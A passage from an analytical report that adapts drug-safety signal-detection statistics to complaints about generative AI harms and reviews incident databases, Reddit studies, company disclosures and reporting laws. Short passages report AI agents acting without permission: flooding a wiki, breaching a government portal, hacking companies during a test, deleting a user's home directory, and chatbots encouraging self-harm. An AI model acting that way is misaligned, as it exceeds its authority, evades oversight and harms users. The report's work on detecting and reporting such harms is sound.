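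One such accident is harmless, but screening produces many. When the expected count is 0.05, the chance of seeing at least one complaint is about 5%. A deployer that tracks 100 versions and features across 200 kinds of harm has 20,000 pairs to check. If every pair had an expected count of 0.05 and no real problem, nearly 1,000 would still have at least one complaint, and therefore a ratio of 20 or more. Sorting by that ratio would rank version B below all of them.

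The information component (IC) deals with this by pulling estimates towards zero when counts are small. Norén credits it to a 1998 paper by Andrew Bate and colleagues, and the Uppsala centre has used it for routine screening since that year. In its original form, it is the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a drug and a reaction appear together on a report, divided by the product of their separate probabilities. The version now in common use adds a half to both the observed count O and the expected count E:

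**IC = log₂[(O + 0.5) ÷ (E + 0.5)]**

An IC of 0 means that the observed count equals the expected count, and each additional unit means that the adjusted ratio of observed to expected doubles. The IC is log₂(12.5 ÷ 2.5) = 2.3 for version B and log₂(1.5 ÷ 0.55) = 1.4 for version C. Adding a half to both counts reduces version B's ratio from 6 to 5, and version C's from 20 to 2.7.

Analysts screen on the lower end of the 95% interval, written IC025. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine* gives a convenient approximation:

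**IC025 ≈ IC − 3.3 ÷ (O + 0.5)^0.5 − 2 ÷ (O + 0.5)^1.5**

The result is 1.3 for version B and −2.3 for version C. The usual threshold for a signal is zero, so version B exceeds it and version C is far below it.

The choice of a half also sets a minimum of three reports for passing the threshold. With two reports, the IC is highest when the expected count is close to zero. It is then log₂(2.5 ÷ 0.5) = 2.3, and its lower bound is −0.3, which is too low to pass.

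*Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection* gives a Bayesian interpretation of the half. The analyst starts with a prior belief about the true ratio of observed to expected reports, in the form of a gamma distribution (a flexible family of curves for positive quantities) with an average of 1. This is equivalent to having already seen half a report where half a report was expected. Each real report then moves the estimate away from 1, and twelve reports move it much further than one report does.

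The IC is also finite when only one product has complaints about a harm. If no other version had any nudity complaints, c would be zero, and neither the PRR nor the ROR would be finite. Analysts often add 0.5 to all four cells, but Hammad and colleagues warn that this correction can inflate the association. The IC's expected count includes version B's own 12 complaints, so it would stay above zero, and the IC would be 4.1.

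### EBGM: learning the prior from the data

Using half a report is a convention that may not suit a particular database. In *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables*, DuMouchel (1999) proposed estimating the prior from the whole table of counts, an approach called empirical Bayes. The table came from the FDA and had millions of cells, most containing 0 or 1.

The method assumes that the pairs fall into two groups, each with its own gamma distribution of true ratios. In a typical fit, most pairs have a true ratio near 1, and a minority have higher and more varied ratios. A program searches for the two distributions, and the proportion of pairs in each group, that make the actual counts most probable. It then uses this mixture as a prior and combines it with each pair's count to get a distribution for that pair's true ratio. The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) is the geometric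 mean of that distribution, and EB05 is its 5th percentile. The usual threshold is an EB05 of at least 2.

Suppose, for example, that the fit puts 90% of pairs in a group whose true ratios cluster around 1, and 10% in a group whose ratios average 4 and vary widely. (These are gamma distributions with parameters (10, 10) and (2, 0.5).) Version C had a 4.7% chance of receiving exactly one complaint if it belongs to the first group, and a 15% chance if it belongs to the second. Since the first group is nine times as large, version C still has a 74% chance of belonging to it, and its EBGM is only 1.5. Version B's 12 complaints are about 1,600 times as probable in the second group as in the first, so version B almost certainly belongs to the second, and its EBGM is 5.4, close to the raw ratio of 6.

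| Measure | Version B (12 reports, 2 expected) | Version C (1 report, 0.05 expected) | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | 6.7 (chi-squared 46) | 20 (chi-squared 4.1) | PRR ≥ 2, chi-squared ≥ 4, at least 3 reports |
| ROR | 6.7 (lower bound 3.7) | 21 (lower bound 2.8) | Lower bound > 1, at least 3 reports |
| IC | 2.3 (lower bound 1.3) | 1.4 (lower bound −2.3) | Lower bound > 0 |
| EBGM | 5.4 (lower bound 3.3) | 1.5 (lower bound 0.6) | Lower bound ≥ 2 |

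The FDA uses an extended version of DuMouchel's method because the PRR makes no adjustment for small counts. A deployer might still do better with the IC. *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection* notes that the fit of DuMouchel's method becomes unstable on small datasets, and a complaints table with a dozen versions and twenty harms is very small by the FDA's standards. Tan and colleagues add that two groups may be too few when a table has many zeros, especially if some pairs are impossible, such as an injection-site reaction to a pill. Complaints tables for generators will have many impossible pairs, since a text-only feature cannot produce a nude picture.

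Shrinkage reduces false signals from small counts, but checking many pairs will still produce some. Among pairs with large expected counts and no real association, about 2.5% will have an IC whose lower bound is above zero, or about 500 false signals in 20,000 such pairs. The EBGM threshold is stricter because it requires good evidence that the harm occurs in reports at least twice as often as expected.

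Researchers do not agree on which measure to use. Hammad and colleagues describe a comparison across several databases in which no algorithm was consistently best and gains in sensitivity often came with losses in precision. Some researchers therefore require several measures to agree. In *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists*, Lin, Cui and colleagues (2026) accepted a signal only if it passed on all four measures. This rule filters out signals based on small counts, but agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because all four measures use the same reports, and will all be wrong if publicity produced those reports.

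A threshold also hides how precise each estimate is. Tan and colleagues give the example of two pairs with the same estimated ratio of 1.5, one with an interval from 1.05 to 4.95 and the other from 1.45 to 1.65. Both count as signals, but the first association could be trivial or serious, while the second is almost certainly modest.

### Masking

Version B's comparator contains every other version, including any bad ones. If 68 of the 88 nudity complaints in the comparator came from version A, which had 8,000 complaints in all, then removing version A leaves 20 nudity complaints among 90,000 and raises version B's PRR from 6.7 to 27. Including version A raised the apparent normal level of nudity complaints and made version B look better than it was. Drug safety analysts call this masking, or competition bias.

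Version B exceeded the threshold despite masking, but masking can hide weaker signals. Suppose version D has 4,000 complaints, five of them about nudity. Its PRR is 1.3 with version A in the comparator and 4.1 without it, so an analyst who ran the screen only once would miss the signal for version D.

Common reports about a product can also mask its rarer harms. Cutroneo and colleagues mention bleeding with anticoagulants and nausea with chemotherapy, which are so familiar that they attract many reports. Those reports increase the drug's total, so any rarer reaction makes up a smaller share of it. Thousands of complaints about a generative model's slow responses could similarly reduce the share of reports about harmful outputs.

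To check for masking, Cutroneo and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis without the suspected competitor. The analyst has to remove all of the competitor's reports, including those about other harms, so the rerun for version B leaves out all 8,000 complaints about version A. An analyst who can choose what to remove can manufacture a signal, so it would be better to set a rule beforehand, such as always repeating the analysis without the version with the most complaints about the harm being studied.

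Because of masking, a low score is poor evidence of safety. Cutroneo and colleagues caution against concluding that a drug protects people from a reaction, even when that reaction is reported significantly less often than expected. The reaction may go unreported more often with that drug.

### When under-reporting cancels

Most harms go unreported, with drugs and presumably with generators too, and it might seem that this alone would make disproportionality useless. In fact much of the under-reporting cancels. Let r₁₁ be the probability that someone reports a case of unrequested nudity from version B, and r₁₂ the probability that someone reports one of version B's other harms. Let r₂₁ and r₂₂ be the corresponding probabilities for the other versions. Each observed count is then the true number of harms multiplied by its own r. Substituting these into ad/bc gives:

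**observed ROR = true ROR × (r₁₁ × r₂₂) ÷ (r₁₂ × r₂₁)**

Here the true ROR is the one the analyst would calculate if people reported every harm.

Suppose people report 0.1% of ordinary harms from the other versions but 1% of nudity, because it upsets them more. Version B is new, and its users are twice as likely to complain about anything, so they report 0.2% of ordinary harms and 2% of nudity. The correction is then (2% × 0.1%) ÷ (0.2% × 1%) = 1, so the observed ROR is correct despite both differences in reporting. Such differences cancel whenever each reporting probability is a factor that depends only on the product multiplied by one that depends only on the harm. They cancel exactly in the ROR, and almost exactly in the PRR when the harm is rare.

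Now suppose a newspaper runs a story about nudity from version B, and the probability of reporting it rises from 2% to 13.4%. The other three probabilities stay the same, so the correction is 6.7. An observed ROR of 6.7 would then correspond to a true ROR of 1, and the increase in reporting would account for the entire signal. A real fault in version B could produce the same table.

van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002), in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*, derive the same result with slightly different notation. They split under-reporting into a general level, an effect of the drug, an effect of the reaction and an effect of the particular combination, and show that only the last biases the ROR. In their notation, the combination effect multiplies two of the four cells and divides the other two, so it enters the ROR to the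 fourth power. An effect of only 1.2 in each cell is therefore enough to double the ratio.

Combination effects can arise without publicity, when people report the same event more readily for one product than for another. Van der Heijden and colleagues give the example of hair loss, which is common with chemotherapy but rarely reported, because patients and doctors accept it as part of treatment. It is rare with terbinafine, an antifungal that people mostly take for unsightly toenails, yet Dutch doctors and pharmacists report it relatively often. Users of generators probably behave similarly. Someone using an adult-oriented app may not report a nude picture that a parent would report immediately if it came from a children's drawing tool. The drawing tool would then have the higher ROR, even if the two produced nudity equally often.

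Publicity can also affect reports about related products. After the cholesterol drug cerivastatin was withdrawn, people also reported more muscle breakdown with other statins. If a story about version B makes users of every version equally more likely to report nudity, the effect cancels out when versions are compared. If it affects reporting for only some of the other versions, the comparator mixes affected and unaffected versions, and the direction of the bias is hard to predict.

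Cutroneo and colleagues suggest calculating disproportionality over time, or before and after the publicity, to see whether the signal came first. They also note that recent studies have found that publicity affects signal detection less than people once feared. For version B, the check would take a few minutes. If ten of the 12 complaints arrived in the week after the newspaper story, they are weak evidence, but if ten came before it, publicity does not explain the signal. A deployer can also estimate the harm rate itself from graded samples of its logs.

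### What to settle before counting complaints about generators

The results of a disproportionality analysis depend heavily on how the analysts select cases, which reactions they count and what they compare them with. Hammad and colleagues cite a review of 100 disproportionality studies in which 78 did not clearly define them. An analyst who makes these choices after seeing the counts can usually find a definition that produces a signal or one that removes it.

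**The harm vocabulary.** Suppose the complaint form has no category for nudity, only one for "offensive content", with 3,000 complaints. If the 2,900 that are not about nudity are spread evenly, version B has 58 of them plus its 12 about nudity. Its PRR for offensive content is then only 1.2, too low to reveal the problem. If the form instead has six overlapping categories for sexual images, the 12 complaints may scatter so that no category has three. *Venous Thromboembolism and Bleeding with Temozolomide-, Bevacizumab-, and Nitrosourea-Based Therapy in Glioma* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by grouping related terms in advance, such as deep vein thrombosis and pulmonary embolism, and counting each report once per group however many of its terms appeared. For unrequested harm, the vocabulary also has to separate users who asked for nudity from users who did not. Complainants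 may be unreliable about this, so it is better to check the logged request.

The comparison complaints should come from the same period, because a complaint category that the deployer added last month will be missing from older complaints and make every new version look worse than it is. They should also come from similar kinds of use. In the Dutch data that van der Heijden and colleagues analysed, reports of possible heart failure were disproportionately common among patients taking diuretics (ROR 1.58), as expected, since doctors prescribe diuretics for heart failure. Similarly, a version offered mainly to artists who draw nudes would have a disproportionate share of complaints about nudity because of how it is used.

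Comparing a drug only with others used for the same patients can remove such false signals. Hammad and colleagues report that SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drug, appeared to be linked to acute kidney injury, but the signal disappeared when researchers made this comparison. However, a narrow comparator can also hide real harms. Many cancer drugs damage the heart, so a new one that also does may look normal when compared only with other cancer drugs. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the full database and using narrower comparators as a check. Adjusting for every factor at once is rarely practical. Norén calculated that dividing the reports by sex, age group, country and quarter of the year would create 324,000 groups.

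Deployers can also fix the comparator's weakest part, its use of other complaints to estimate exposure, by measuring exposure from their logs. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* explains that analysts with insurance records can calculate expected counts from actual exposure and use them in DuMouchel's method without modifying it. If the logs show that version B made 10% of all images, the expected count is 10 of the 100 nudity complaints, so the actual count of 12 is unremarkable. The earlier expected count of 2 was too low because version B's users had few other problems to report. The log-based calculation still assumes that users of all versions are equally likely to report nudity.

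**Defining the product.** Drug databases can list the same drug under brand names, generic names, research codes and misspellings, which Lin and colleagues merged before counting. Generators have the opposite problem, since one version name can cover several configurations. If all 12 nudity complaints came from a single preset with 200 complaints, the PRR for that preset would be 68, ten times the PRR for version B as a whole. But splitting every version by preset, filter and date would leave most cells empty, so a sensible approach is to screen by version and then examine the configurations within any version that stands out.

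Some harms arise only from combinations. In the Dutch data, the odds ratio for diuretics and heart failure was 1.29 among patients who were not taking anti-inflammatory painkillers and 3.04 among those who were, consistent with other evidence that the painkillers make diuretics less effective. A deployer could compare a preset's ratio across model versions in the same way. The deployer also has to decide whether to count one model or both when two work together, such as when a language model rewrites a user's request for an image model. Drug researchers disagree about the equivalent question. The study of muscle breakdown counted only the main suspected drug in each report, while Hou and colleagues counted every drug mentioned.

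When there are very few products, one version can dominate the average it is compared with, which limits its observed-to-expected ratio. If a version receives 80% of all complaints, its observed count can be at most 1.25 times its expected count, even if every nudity complaint concerns it, so its IC cannot exceed 0.32. Norén points out this weakness and suggests the odds ratio for such data.

**Duplicates.** Suppose seven of version B's 12 complaints contain the same viral screenshot. Counting them once leaves six separate incidents. The PRR falls to 3.4 and the lower bound of the IC falls from 1.3 to just above zero, so one more duplicate would remove the signal. Separate incidents can also be less independent than they look. When Norén tested an early duplicate detector on Norwegian reports, it flagged three that concerned different patients but came from the same dentist, about the same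 drug and reaction. Such reports are genuine, but they are weaker evidence than three from unconnected dentists. Similarly, a journalist or campaigner may submit a dozen complaints from one afternoon's testing. A deployer can detect this by counting accounts as well as complaints.

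## Public reports of harm from generative models

People outside a company cannot see its logs or its users' complaints, so they must rely on public reports. Most of these come from news stories, which two large databases collect.

### How the two main databases gather cases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection that volunteers and editors maintain. It defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. Anyone can submit an article through a web form, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that each incident had between 1 and 58 reports. One of their examples, a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet, is a clear case of unrequested harm.

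A small number of people submit most of the reports in the database. In 2026 Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the submissions. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, so the contents of the database depend on which publications they read. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. The Guardian supplied the most articles (143), followed by The Verge (95).

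The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which depends less on individual readers. A news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and irrelevant material. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. Both collections have since grown, to over 17,000 entries in the OECD monitor and over 1,600 in the AI Incident Database, according to *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026).

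The OECD monitor's tenfold higher count may overstate how much more harm it has found. It processes news in four-day windows, so an article that appears a week after the first one may become a separate incident. It also includes composite stories, which describe a general pattern instead of one event. The AI Incident Database can undercount. According to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), it has a "variant" category for events that resemble an earlier incident in their causes and harms. If editors file the tenth case of a known failure as a variant, the number of incidents stays the same.

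Entries also differ greatly in scale. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, quotes an estimate that Grok produced 6,700 sexualised images an hour in the weeks around New Year 2026, presumably mostly on request. A count of entries could give that episode the same weight as a single suicide.

### The filters a harm must pass

Mengesha and colleagues list six filters between a harm and a database entry. Suppose again that a user asks for a picture of a nurse at work and gets pornography:

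| Filter | What has to happen | How the case could be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | A child sees the picture and tells nobody |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | The user takes it for a web search result |
| Recording | Someone makes and keeps a record | The user closes the window without a screenshot |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The user complains only to the deployer |
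| Capture | The database picks up the report | Only a local Polish newspaper covers it |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | An editor sees no harm in it |

A harm with an even chance of passing each filter would have a 1 in 64 chance of passing all six. Real chances vary widely. Mengesha and colleagues rate them highest for sudden, dramatic harms to English speakers who can make themselves heard, such as a shocking chatbot output that goes viral, and lowest for slow, diffuse harms, such as a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The fake nude video of Taylor Swift passed every filter because a journalist made it and its subject was famous. A similar video of an unknown woman would probably have gone unrecorded.

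Even a large incident can stay out of public reports when the developer does not disclose it. In September 2026, outside researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

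These filters change over time, which makes trends hard to interpret. Booth reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but one of the database's editors attributes part of the rise to greater media scrutiny. The database can also prompt news coverage. Abraham and colleagues describe a post on its blog about deepfake fraud that The Guardian turned into a story four days later, with a headline that called the post a study.

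Abraham and colleagues tested how well the database follows real trends in self-driving car testing, where better records exist. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. The researchers compared those reports, month by month, with self-driving incidents in the database from 2019 to early 2025 and found a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They also assigned each month a phase, such as "rapid expansion", separately from each series. The two phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Allowing for news delays of up to six months did not produce a significant correlation.

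Some of the disagreement probably arose because the two series cover different events. The database series seems to have included incidents outside California, as well as Tesla crashes in which a human was supervising the car. It also never had more than four incidents in a month, and counts that small would follow almost any trend poorly. The comparison is good evidence against using news counts to follow monthly changes, but weaker evidence about whether they would reveal a tenfold rise over several years.

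### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to get around the filters for one harm by combining the databases with usage figures. Among conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, they asked how often the AI system encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, and they compared 2024 with 2025. Most of these cases are unrequested harm, since someone who seeks support has not asked for encouragement to die.

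The analysis began with incident databases, which should give at least a minimum count of harms. A language model searched the AI Incident Database for matching entries and estimated how many instances of harm each one described. It found two entries for 2024, each about one suicide, for a harm count of two. For 2025, it found 12 entries, with a harm count between 10,014 and 110,025.

Nearly all of that increase came from two composite entries. One covered an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covered an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm. OpenAI's number describes people at risk, regardless of what the chatbot told them, so it does not belong in a count of harms. A third composite entry covered a warning from the American Psychological Association. Without these three entries, 2025 has six about individual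 people and three about safety tests in which a chatbot gave harmful responses.

The OECD monitor needed even more cleaning. It had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The researchers then estimated the totals from usage data. They multiplied ChatGPT's weekly users by the American share, about 18%, and scaled the result up to include other chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They applied OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They multiplied the number of such conversations by the failure rate of ChatGPT's default model at the time, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

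| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations at risk | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

By this estimate, total harm rose while harm per conversation fell by 44%. Someone who looked only at the number of incidents would have concluded that talking to chatbots was becoming more dangerous.

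The harmful share is almost entirely an assumption. The 0.60 for 2024 is the 60% failure rate that Mengesha and colleagues used as an input, and the 0.33 for 2025 is an average of the three later rates, weighted by the number of conversations in each part of the year. OpenAI measured those failure rates on what it called "challenging" conversations about suicide and self-harm, but the researchers applied them to every at-risk conversation on every company's chatbot.

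If only one at-risk conversation in ten is that difficult, and chatbots handle the other nine properly, there were 240,000 harmful conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, a tenth of the published estimates. The harmful share of at-risk conversations still falls by 44%, from 6% to 3.3%. If chatbots also fail in 5% of the easier conversations in both years, the totals become 420,000 and 940,000, and the harmful share falls by only a quarter, from 10.5% to 7.8%. If the failure rate in the easier conversations instead rose by three percentage points between the two years, the harmful share would not fall.

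Such a rise seems unlikely in models that were improving so much on difficult conversations, so the direction of the trend is more believable than the totals. Caution is still warranted because models can degrade over very long conversations, and several of the best-known suicides followed thousands of messages.

Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in each year's harm and 1.5 in each year's exposure. Their simulation gave a 58.6% probability that exposure was rising while harm per conversation fell, and a 9.8% probability that both were rising. The remaining 31.6% was too uncertain to classify. The totals could easily be ten times too high, so a factor of two is probably too small for them. It may be too large for the trend, because the simulation treats errors in the two years as independent, and a mistake about the share of difficult conversations would affect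 both years similarly.

The estimates also show roughly how few harmful conversations reach a database. Six entries about individual people in 2025, compared with an estimated 400,000 to 4 million harmful conversations, is one entry for every 67,000 to 670,000 conversations. For drug reactions, the median share that reached a reporting system was about 1 in 17. This comparison somewhat overstates how much better reporting is in medicine, because most of the conversations presumably led to nothing that a journalist would write about.

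### Harms described on social media

Many harms that people describe online never become news. Rowe and colleagues, most of them at Google, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and it flagged 575,000 as describing harm from AI. The model summarised each flagged post and extracted short descriptions of the problem. It then merged similar descriptions and sorted the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, without starting from an existing list of harms.

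They compared the result with the MIT AI Risk Repository, an expert list of 24 kinds of risk. The Reddit categories covered 13 of them fully and 8 partly. The three they missed included the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems, which individuals rarely connect with their own experience. The Reddit posts also revealed several harms that the expert list lacks:

- grief when a company retires or changes an AI companion
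- extra work for employees whose managers adopt AI too early
- unfair treatment of gig workers by the algorithms that set their pay
- the use of people's data for training without their consent

About 8,500 posts expressed grief over AI companions. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model permanently. Rowe and colleagues could see the effect on posts within days. Grief over a retired model involves no harmful output, but posts about AI agents acting without permission, which rose steeply in early 2026, can describe unrequested harm. In one, a user came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory.

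The total of 575,000 posts is a poor estimate of unrequested harm. The largest category, at 45% of posts, was user frustration. Others covered billing, account bans and deliberately made deepfakes. The total also includes posts that expressed anxiety about AI without describing any event.

The filter also made mistakes. Two researchers checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged posts, and their results imply that 35 of the flagged posts and one of the unflagged posts described AI harm. At those rates, about 170,000 of the 575,000 flagged posts did not describe AI harm, and the filter missed up to 100,000 posts that did. Rowe and colleagues report a sensitivity of 97%, which is correct for the 100 posts checked. But unflagged posts outnumber flagged ones by about nine to one in the full collection, so the true sensitivity is probably closer to 80%, although one missed post is very weak evidence for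 any figure.

Reddit's users are also younger, more educated, and more likely to be male and American than the general public, and nobody can check most of their stories against a log. The posts are better for discovering kinds of harm than for estimating how often each kind occurs. A deployer could use the subcategories as draft categories for its own complaint form.

### Complaints to regulators and companies' own disclosures

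Drug regulators receive complaints directly from patients, but users of generative models may be less likely to contact a government agency. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll of consumers who had reported problems with products of all kinds. Of these consumers, 81% told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. A chatbot's deployer is its service provider and often its manufacturer too, so it will probably receive most complaints. Regulators may matter more for people harmed by a model they don't use, such as a woman who appears in a fake nude and has no account through which to complain.

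Some companies publish reports of incidents themselves. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary process for disclosing unexpected or concerning behaviour, along with six reports from the previous six months. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* lists the kinds of behaviour the framework covers, including acting without authorisation, coordinating with other models and evading oversight. Ordinary harmful outputs, such as a harmful picture or bad advice, would fit poorly into these categories.

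Companies' own reports can contain details that journalists could not obtain, because the companies have the logs. But the companies choose what to publish and when. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked. A rise in voluntary disclosures may therefore reflect a change in company policy or pressure from a reporter rather than more incidents.

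### What companies must report by law

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Providers | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents | Duties for these systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
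| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier developers | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours |

The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Illinois's law, which is similar to New York's, also takes effect in 2027.

Most unrequested harms, such as pornography produced in response to a harmless request, fall well below these thresholds. Mengesha and colleagues describe the California and New York laws as covering only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the recent cases in which AI agents broke into outside systems has clearly met the states' definition.

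The EU's definition is wider and includes death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. A suicide that followed a chatbot's encouragement might qualify, and so might a fake nude of a real person, if the Act covers the system that produced it. But lawyers disagree even about whether OpenAI had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The EU's AI Office judged the company's disclosure of that attack insufficient and opened an investigation. None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports they receive, so outside analysts may gain little from them.

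China's reporting rules may cover more of what happens in ordinary use. Mengesha and colleagues write that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had adopted AI-specific reporting mandates. Wei and Heim, however, describe a Chinese regulation of August 2023 that requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems. Pornography is illegal in China, so a provider there might have to report an unrequested nude picture that a Californian company could leave unreported.

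Before California passed its law, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) supported a broader system in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They recommended adverse event reporting because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, and they advised setting thresholds to suit each policy's purpose. California's threshold is suited to learning about near-catastrophes, but a regulator looking for rare harms in everyday use would need a much lower one.

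### Designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, and identified seven choices that designers of any reporting system have to make. The last column below, which is not part of their study, contains suggestions for applying these choices to unrequested harm.

| Choice | Options | For unrequested harm |
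|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning |
| Senders and receivers | Users, victims, companies, employees, outsiders, governments | Users and victims report to deployers, and deployers to an independent body |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Safety and rights |
| Level of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm | Near misses and harms |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary for users, mandatory for deployers |
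| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Confidential |
| Follow-up | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Public release of reports without personal details |

The choice of goal affects most of the other choices. Wei and Heim find that few systems manage to pursue learning and accountability together, because a company that expects a fine for every incident it reports has a reason to report fewer. American aviation uses separate systems for the two goals. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects voluntary reports from pilots and other staff and removes their names. The aviation regulator generally cannot use those reports to punish anyone. NASA's system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975.

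Other industries have struggled to copy it. A similar scheme for railways, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, because they compete fiercely and already share little about their models. This is a good reason to make at least some of the deployer's reporting mandatory.

A reporting mandate needs precise definitions. Some American states required companies to report data breaches unless the data was encrypted, and companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. A rule about harmful outputs "that users did not request" would invite similar evasion, since a deployer could argue that nearly any prompt implied a request for the resulting output. The rule would have to specify how to treat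 cases like Grok's "spicy" preset.

Near misses are much more common than harms in most industries. For a generator, a near miss might be a harmful picture that an output filter blocks before the user sees it. A deployer can have its filter count every picture it blocks, whereas in a hospital someone has to notice a near miss and write it down. Confidential reporting has an advantage over anonymous reporting because a deployer that knows which account a complaint came from can find the exchange in its logs.

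### Whether disproportionality would work on public reports

Nobody appears to have published a disproportionality analysis of AI incident reports. A few searches of preprints and the medical literature found none. The nearest work was Abraham and colleagues' comparison with Californian collision records.

The arithmetic would be easy. Tan and colleagues explain that the PRR and ROR need only the four counts of a two-by-two table. The AI Incident Database has fields for the developer and the deployer, and researchers have used language models to classify its incidents by type of harm. Suppose that, of 1,600 incidents, 60 concern one company's chatbot and 40 concern self-harm. The expected number that concern both is 1.5, and six would be enough to bring the lower bound of the information component above zero.

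The result would probably reflect news coverage more than harm. Journalists concentrate on particular combinations of product and harm, so under-reporting does not cancel out. After the first lawsuit over a chatbot and a suicide, reporters look for other suicides involving the same chatbot, and families come forward. Six reported incidents could easily come from the coverage that follows one lawsuit.

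Missing product names create a similar bias. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Richards and colleagues found that most incidents with neither a known developer nor a known deployer involve deepfakes. Journalists can identify the tool behind a deepfake more often for some products than for others. A picture that Grok posts publicly on X is visibly from Grok, while one made with free software on a home computer usually carries no sign of its source. Grok would therefore appear to produce deepfakes more often than the free software, even if both produced them equally often.

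Many of the news stories behind the entries also omit the model version, the settings and the exact request, so an analyst often cannot distinguish unrequested harm from misuse. Companies could supply these details, but Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents had an official response since the database began tagging such responses in 2023. The OECD monitor has more entries, but an analyst would first have to remove duplicates and composite stories. In the self-harm study, removing them left 3 of 77 matches.

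An analyst could still run the calculation as an exploratory exercise, using only incidents with a known product and repeating it without the most heavily covered story. Reading individual entries is probably more useful. If a deployer learns from a news story that another organization's helpline chatbot gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders, it can search its own logs for similar conversations without knowing how many other incidents the database contains.

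## Feedback and complaints from users of the product

A deployer can learn of harms directly from its users, without waiting for the news. Users can rate a reply, press a report button or write to the support team. These channels form the deployer's own spontaneous reporting system. It has the main weakness of medical reporting systems, which is that an unknown share of harms goes unreported. A problem less common in medicine is that some harmful outputs please the people they harm, who then have little reason to complain.

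### Who complains, about what, and when

Anthropic lets users of its chatbot Claude rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and either rating sends the company the full text of the conversation. Anthropic warns that users who give ratings may not be typical, and that the rated conversations probably over-represent very good and very bad ones.

People in serious trouble may be unable to complain. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes Jim, a British sign-maker who talked to Grok for hours at a time and entered a psychiatric hospital under the Mental Health Act in April 2025. He suspected the chatbot but could not make himself understood, and it took months for anyone to make the connection. His family had encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still. He eventually learned of similar cases from a news article about The Human Line, a support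 group that has since collected 376 self-reported psychiatric emergencies involving various chatbots. People may go to such a group because it offers help in return for a report.

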